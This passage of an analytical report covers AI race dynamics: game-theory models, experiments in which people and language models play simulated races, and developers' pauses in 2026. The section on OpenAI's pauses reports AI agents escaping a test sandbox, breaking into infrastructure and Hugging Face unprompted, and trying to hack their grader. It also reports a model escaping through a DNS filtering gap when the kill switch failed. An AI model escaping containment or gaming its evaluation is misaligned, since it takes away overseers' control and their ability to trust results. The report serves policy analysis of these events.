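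Suppose a state thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping AGI under control and its rival has an 80% chance, and it considers a disaster ten times as bad as victory is good. Winning the race instead of losing it then lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth as much to the state as the victory itself. If the state considered a disaster a hundred times as bad, the lower risk would be worth ten times as much as the victory. Both sides can believe this at once, since each can think itself the more careful. Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who have all justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

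This gives states another reason to share methods for controlling AI, as Rendall and colleagues propose. If the rival's chance of success rises from 80% to 88%, four fifths of the saviour premium disappears, even though the disaster would be just as bad and the prize just as large.

Rivals may also find it hard to persuade each other that a danger is real. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers what a country should do if one of its AI systems makes a sophisticated attempt to cheat in its training or safety tests. The country might want to warn others, but they could suspect a trick to slow them down. The paper proposes building tamper-resistant monitoring into AI chips, so that the country could prove what had happened without revealing the rest of its work. A warning that rivals can check could change their estimate of the shared loss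 much more reliably than a speech or an open letter can.

### The link between speed and danger

The last assumption is that racing is more dangerous than going slowly, and that everybody knows by how much. The results depend heavily on this amount. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a winner-takes-all race between equal states, if racing carries a 15% risk, a catastrophe would have to cost 1.59 times the value of victory for a mutual pause to be stable. For the same increase in speed, the threshold is 6.77 at a 5% risk and 0.29 at a 30% risk. A government that accepts every other premise of the model can therefore reach the opposite conclusion by disagreeing about how much a pause would reduce the risk.

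A slower pace may not be safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties are still unknown, from the danger of keeping a model of a given strength in use. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn how to make each new model safe, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. If the danger from use were the only one and were the same at every level of capability, a slowdown would increase the total risk. In Gan's main scenario, the two dangers are equally large at full speed, and the extra time for safety research makes delay worthwhile overall.

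In that scenario, more safety research reduces the risk much less than more time does. If every laboratory had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5% but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule.

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for danger during a pause. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and any AI ahead of it remains dangerous until safety knowledge catches up. Two equally advanced firms can agree to wait if they are only a little ahead of safety knowledge. If they are far ahead, waiting would mean giving up years of growth while still exposed to the danger. Beyond a certain distance they prefer to race, however much they trust each other. Rivals who postpone a pause can therefore lose the option, even if the prize, the danger and their opinion of each other stay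 the same.

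## How people and AI models behave in simulated AI races

Most of the models described so far assume that each country or company works out its best move and makes it. But people may misjudge the odds, copy a rival or panic when they fall behind. To see how much this matters, researchers have had people, and more recently AI models, play simulated AI races and similar games.

### Four years of strategy games

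The longest record comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Groups from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses played most of them. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 included somebody who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to.

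Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, such as recruiting researchers or blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. All the teams commit before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The race is to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

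Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly give frequencies in words, not counts. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other, and they often neglected safety while stressing it to governments. Governments backed their own companies in most games and competed directly in a large minority. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke it in secret. The trailing side attacked to stop the leader in quite a few games, as Katzke and Futerman would expect.

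No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew that the technology could harm everyone, but this did not stop them at the last moment. However, teams often faced the decision on the final turn, when waiting would have meant finishing the game without the technology. People may also take risks in a game that they would not take in reality.

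Governments usually brought about cooperation by taking over their companies or forming partnerships with them. The best outcomes followed when players recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and signed treaties with strict verification. Pausing before anyone had built AGI also helped. Hurried negotiations near the end usually failed.

The facilitators came to think that rivals also need to guarantee the survival of each other's systems of government. This guarantee, like Aschenbrenner's proposed promise not to interfere in China's affairs, would reduce what a winner could gain, but the facilitators could not say what would stop a winner from breaking it.

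The researchers designed the game, ran it and decided the results of players' actions, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They observed that China usually acted more consistently than the United States to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Since about two thirds of the games took place in Britain or the United States, this may only show how Western players imagine China. The designers also meant the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the players' racing is not surprising. The facilitators didn't vary the prize or the shared loss from game to game, so the games cannot show whether higher stakes lead to more racing.

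### A laboratory race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had much more control over what players faced in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and matched them in pairs, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player represented a company competing for "technological supremacy" in a game adapted from the evolutionary race model of Han, Pereira and colleagues.

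In every round, both players choose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moves a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Each round also earns both players 1 unit if both choose safe and 2 units if both choose unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 units and the safe player gets 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, there is a 20% chance that the race ends. Whoever is ahead then gets a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

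The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. A player who loses the race does not face this risk.

The paper's formulas give the following average earnings for a player if both players stick to one choice throughout. The last row shows what people did from the second round onwards.

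| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| This player unsafe alone | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| This player safe alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe choices by people | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, so the better choice depends on how likely the rival is to stay safe. At 60%, a player should stay safe only if there is at least a 68% chance that the rival will too, while at 90%, a 3% chance is enough. Players who compared these options would have been much more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people chose unsafe development equally often at both levels.

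Real players could also change their choices during the race, so Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model in which some players copy their rival's last move. When players in the model strongly favour whatever earns most, unsafe development almost disappears at a maximum risk of 90%. The model fitted people's behaviour best when its players chose much more randomly.

The researchers registered only the comparison between the 60% and 90% treatments in advance. They added the 10% treatment after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was about 8 percentage points higher in that treatment, but the difference is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for players' sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. Nationality could matter because 69% of the players in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% and 43%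 in the other two.

The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This pattern resembles play in a stag hunt, and it means one reckless move can start a cycle of unsafe play. A player's attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe play.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had just chosen safe development were more likely to switch to unsafe development if they were behind, but this result is barely statistically significant and depends on which other variables the analysis includes. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against treating the associations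 as causal.

The prize was always 100 units, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger prize makes people race harder. It varied only a danger that falls on the winner alone. A player who comes second to a reckless rival keeps the small amount earned along the way, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would harm both sides. The experiment therefore tests whether people become more careful to protect their own winnings, not whether fear of a common disaster makes them cooperate.

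### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game, usually against copies of themselves. Most were small and inexpensive, though they included Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

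The models also differed in how they responded to the danger, as these rates of unsafe play over whole races show.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 58% | 12% |
| 60% | 80% | 72% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 70% | 54% | 63% | 57% | 15% |

All three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing unsafe development almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of unsafe choices, 33%, suggests that it also played safe at 60%. Two players who always make the same choice would earn the most with this pattern, because being unsafe together earns slightly more than being safe together at 10% and much less at 60% and 90%.

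GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but this did not make it a good substitute for people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. It barely predicted the choices of GPT-5-nano, which depended more on the model's position in the race.

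Instructions could outweigh all of this. When the researchers gave a model's fictional executive the most risk-seeking of six personality levels instead of the least, unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how an AI system would act for a real company with its own instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. Larger models may do better, but a series of sensible-looking choices does not prove that a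 model has weighed the risk.

The study also included races with three, four and five players, mainly with the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither result supports the prediction, made by most versions of the 2013 race model, that more competitors mean more danger. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the study cannot isolate the effect of competition. Like the human experiment, it kept the prize at 100 and included no shared loss.

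### Games with a shared loss

Economists and biologists have studied a shared loss in another game, which is about climate change. Six players each receive €40 and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep their remaining money. Otherwise, they may all lose it. In the original human experiment, described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, the probability of this loss was 10%, 50% or 90%.

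If everyone contributes equally and the group just reaches the target, each player keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps €36 on average when the risk is 10%, but only €4 when it is 90%. A large shared loss gives players a strong reason to cooperate, although contributing is pointless if the others won't.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target. Even when the risk was 90%, only about half succeeded. This is the most direct experimental evidence here that a larger shared loss encourages restraint. It also shows that people can fail to avoid a probable disaster even when they know the odds, can see one another's contributions and would all gain by cooperating.

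AI models behaved differently in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which had five of them play this game at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty. Four of the models contributed about an equal share of the target at every level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only cost them money. When the researchers asked separately which strategy paid better, several models answered correctly but kept contributing about the same amount.

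The original prompt may have encouraged this cooperation by stating that the group "must" reach the target and hinting at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues removed the moral language and told the models that only their own final payment mattered, most contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. The models' cooperation was therefore mostly a fixed habit rather than a response to the size of the shared loss. If so, their restraint in a simulated race would not show that they were responding to the danger.

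The climate game has no race, since nobody wins a prize for finishing first. None of these experiments varies the prize or combines a race with a shared loss. To test both together, an experiment would need to give players something valuable outside the race that an accident could destroy. It would not be enough for the winner's accident to wipe out the loser's earnings too, because the loser has usually earned very little.

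With Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs and a maximum risk of 30%, a player who is always unsafe against a rival who is always safe earns about 26 units more than they would by staying safe. This advantage would disappear if the winner's accident also destroyed something worth at least 87 units to each player, which is nearly as much as the prize.

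## Competition and restraint among developers, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers risk their investors' money and, if their own chief executives are right, everyone's lives, whereas players in a simulated race risk only a few pounds or losing a game. For more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the developers published warnings and safety rules but kept racing. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work on their most advanced models.

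### Warnings without a slowdown

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Gizmodo lists Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the signers.

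No leading developer paused during the six months the letter requested. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing the company's schedule, not agreeing to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

Amodei argued in 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, though he heads a company that gained from not pausing. But governments could have used the time, since none had an institute for testing AI models until that autumn.

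On 30 May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit them to any action, and their three rival companies kept competing. If the three men believed the statement, their belief alone was not enough to slow them down.

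### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels of danger, like the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. The company promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards for its level. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Such a promise is easy to make because it requires a company to pause only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

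Sixteen companies made a common set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether it had crossed that limit, and the commitments carried no penalties.

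METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with safety frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks typically set out which abilities would be dangerous, how the company will protect its model weights, and when it will stop a release. Zhipu, the only company from mainland China among the original sixteen, is not on the list. By 2026 the law also required some of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to legislation in California and the European Union, so it is weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

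Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. A clause Anthropic added in 2024 said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because this would add little to the total risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the danger. Google DeepMind warned more generally that it might not adopt some measures unless others did.

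The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If terrorists can already use a rival's model to design a weapon, a second model with the same ability adds little danger. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because every badly controlled model is another chance of disaster. If two such models each carry an independent 10% risk, the second raises the total from 10% to 19%.

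The clauses also make the frameworks conditional promises, which suit a stag hunt. A company can hold back without fearing that a reckless rival will exploit its caution indefinitely. But it also decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, when it stands to gain by finding that they are not. The least careful developer can therefore lower the standard for the others.

#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

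In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its new policy separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was less clear than it had hoped in 2023, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could reach the highest level of security without outside help.

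Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It also said it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the argument that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety, since the company committed to delay only when it could slow down from a position in front.

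Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. The main value of Anthropic's old policy was that it committed the company to limits before it was tempted to exceed them. As in a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic gave up that protection because it expected to lose ground to rivals if it held back alone.

### OpenAI's two pauses

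OpenAI was the first to slow down in 2026. That summer, AI agents escaped its test environment during cybersecurity tests for which the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them.

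On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the newest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported the pause as a response to the Hugging Face breach. SmarterX adds that OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework.

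OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Fortune describes a system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and give them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they cannot, they have to pause the run. SmarterX estimates that the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. If OpenAI keeps it up, this is a larger sacrifice than a two-week delay, because the monitoring uses that computing power every day.

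Anthropic did not join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. OpenAI did not fall far behind. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards and still released it. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company this short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run if it can use the chips to serve customers.

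The second pause began on 20 September, after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

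During the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which made unauthorized behaviour more of a concern. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would have had little reason to propose this requirement if it expected to skip the work itself.

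### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeated that pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but argued that developers had to slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

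*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. This is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

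Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic leads by three months, it has put nearly half its lead at risk. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

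During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models, so they will start the large training run with better methods than they had in November. The company may therefore sell its next model six weeks late but lose only a few days on the way to automating AI research. The delay is a commercial sacrifice that does little to slow the technology, though it could still reduce the danger if Anthropic uses the time to prevent the theft of its model weights.

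The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic maintained it, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thought in September could greatly reduce the risk.

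In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic is offering to slow to 85.

Other releases that autumn showed that the race had barely slowed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to begin pretraining its next model. OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, although in September Hassabis had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

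### What caused the restraint

The delays differ in what came before them and in the other motives that could explain them.

| Delay | What the company gave up | Recent incident | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face breach | Its own safety framework; scarce computing power |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Eleven days of work on its strongest models | Escape of a research model | Growing pressure from governments |
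| OpenAI, late September | Early release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The same escape | A White House meeting the next day |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks before pretraining its next model | None, according to Amodei | Reputation with investors; support for its proposed law |

Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses best. The September pause began on the day of the escape, so another trigger is unlikely. Axios reported in July that Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He had led a company that built ever stronger models while warning of extinction, so the breach seems to have affected him in a way the abstract risk had not. OpenAI also accepted lasting costs for monitoring and isolation, which suggests its beliefs changed, although these measures also protect it from lawsuits and further embarrassment.

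Amodei denies that an incident, or a credible concern about one, caused Anthropic's delay. This may be true of the immediate decision, but an incident was one of the reasons he gave for coming to support a slowdown. In January 2026 he had written that even a substantial slowdown was untenable. By September he was calling for one, saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's models had been involved in similar, less severe incidents.

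An accident at a rival had therefore helped persuade him that the shared loss would be large and come soon. But the accident happened in the same months as the acceleration, so nobody can tell whether either alone would have persuaded him.

Forecasts of powerful AI had a less consistent effect. In June 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro argued that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and that the world should have the option of slowing down or pausing. Clark complained that he was driving a car with "a gas pedal" and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic did not slow down at the time. A forecast of self-improving AI raises both the value of winning the race and the loss that everyone could share, whereas the breach made the danger more vivid without making winning more valuable.

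Pressure from governments was also growing. The US government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks in June and then restricted the release of OpenAI's. Such pressure gives developers a reason to show that they can restrain themselves before a government does it. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the evening before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing may be a coincidence, because the model's training was already on hold.

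Anthropic also had investors to consider. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had remarked in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to postpone the sale. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the sale, whereas a company that only wanted to impress buyers would have announced it before. But a listed company still cares about its share price, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*.

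If the delay caused that rise, investors either did not see it as much of a sacrifice or valued Anthropic's reputation for safety more than six weeks of progress. One morning's trading is too little evidence to establish either explanation, but it weakens the claim that a delay this long is commercially ruinous.

### Why the companies did not slow down together

Each delay in the table was one company's decision, although by then many people in the industry wanted a joint slowdown. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI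 and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The Decoder summarizes the central problem it describes as pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

In early September Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff. Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his call for a slowdown (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had already objected to a slowdown. Although the developers that would have had to slow down first had apparently all agreed, they did not announce a joint pause.

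#### Competition law

American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rival AI developers agreed to delay their products, a court might treat them as a cartel, even if their motive was good. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for conspiring to hold back research on pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement to slow AI would have a better purpose than the carmakers' alleged agreement, but it would also restrict research among competitors.

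*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops certain work and other developers learn of the failure. They then pause related work too, until everyone has adequate precautions. The scheme would work most reliably if developers promised in advance to take part, but that promise creates legal risk. A company can safely pause alone or announce the conditions under which it would pause, but negotiating those conditions with a rival is much riskier.

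Amodei has called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants government support for them. OpenAI likewise proposes combining collective action by developers with government intervention. Congress could exempt such coordination from competition law, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies some protection when they carry out government-approved voluntary agreements. Companies that would rather not slow down could also be using competition law as an excuse, and offering them an exemption would help test this.

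#### Distrust and the lack of checks

An exemption would not make the companies trust each other. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic replied in effect that it was already careful enough, and a company that believes this sees little reason to stop alongside a rival. A pact would also have to cover developers that had not asked for one. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This limits how long an American pact could last before its members began to worry about losing their lead.

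The companies would also need a common measure of speed. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that he expects and hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He later proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and so falls as models improve. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they understood their models better.

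Pachocki himself pointed out that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could cheat. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would stay within the limit because it would score badly on ordinary words containing that letter.

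It may be easier to check how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to disclose how they divide their computing power and an independent auditor to verify the figures. The companies would then shift computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and researching safety. In one illustration, the share used to make AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is more than a hundred times the effect they and their colleagues attribute to Anthropic's six-week delay, and it would cost the companies correspondingly more.

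Developers have made more progress in letting outsiders watch them. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a trial with four outside organizations, including METR. This was the clearest case that autumn of one company matching another's safety measure, though by then the White House had also encouraged such access. An evaluator working inside two rival companies could tell each that the other is keeping a promise, without revealing either company's secrets.

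### The dispute over staying at the frontier

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of public figures attacked the company in a public statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause.

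The signers had little else in common. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they included Max Tegmark, whose institute organized the 2023 pause letter, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Some signers had founded other AI companies. Tegmark and Verdon almost certainly wanted different remedies, so the statement is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for a slowdown.

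Amodei's defence is that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He describes a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its precautions. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

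OpenAI's decision to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic promised to do the same fits this account. But a developer can copy a rival's precautions and still match its speed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to compete on both precautions and speed, and that the gain in safety is not worth the added speed if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, Anthropic could have some of the same influence from second place.

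Lifland disagrees with Amodei about what would make AI safe. He expects developers to need many years to learn how to align superintelligence, not a few months of careful work. No company could wait that long alone, and the American lead over China is much too short for a domestic slowdown to suffice. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

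## Washington and Beijing in 2026

American developers could not slow down for long without worrying about China. In 2026, the US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI again, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. Before each meeting, the US government accused Chinese organizations of taking American AI or restricted their access to chips, but each meeting still produced something on AI.

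| Summit | American measure beforehand | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | White House memo on the theft of frontier AI | A promise of new talks on AI safety |
| Washington, 23–25 September | Accusation against six Chinese companies | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
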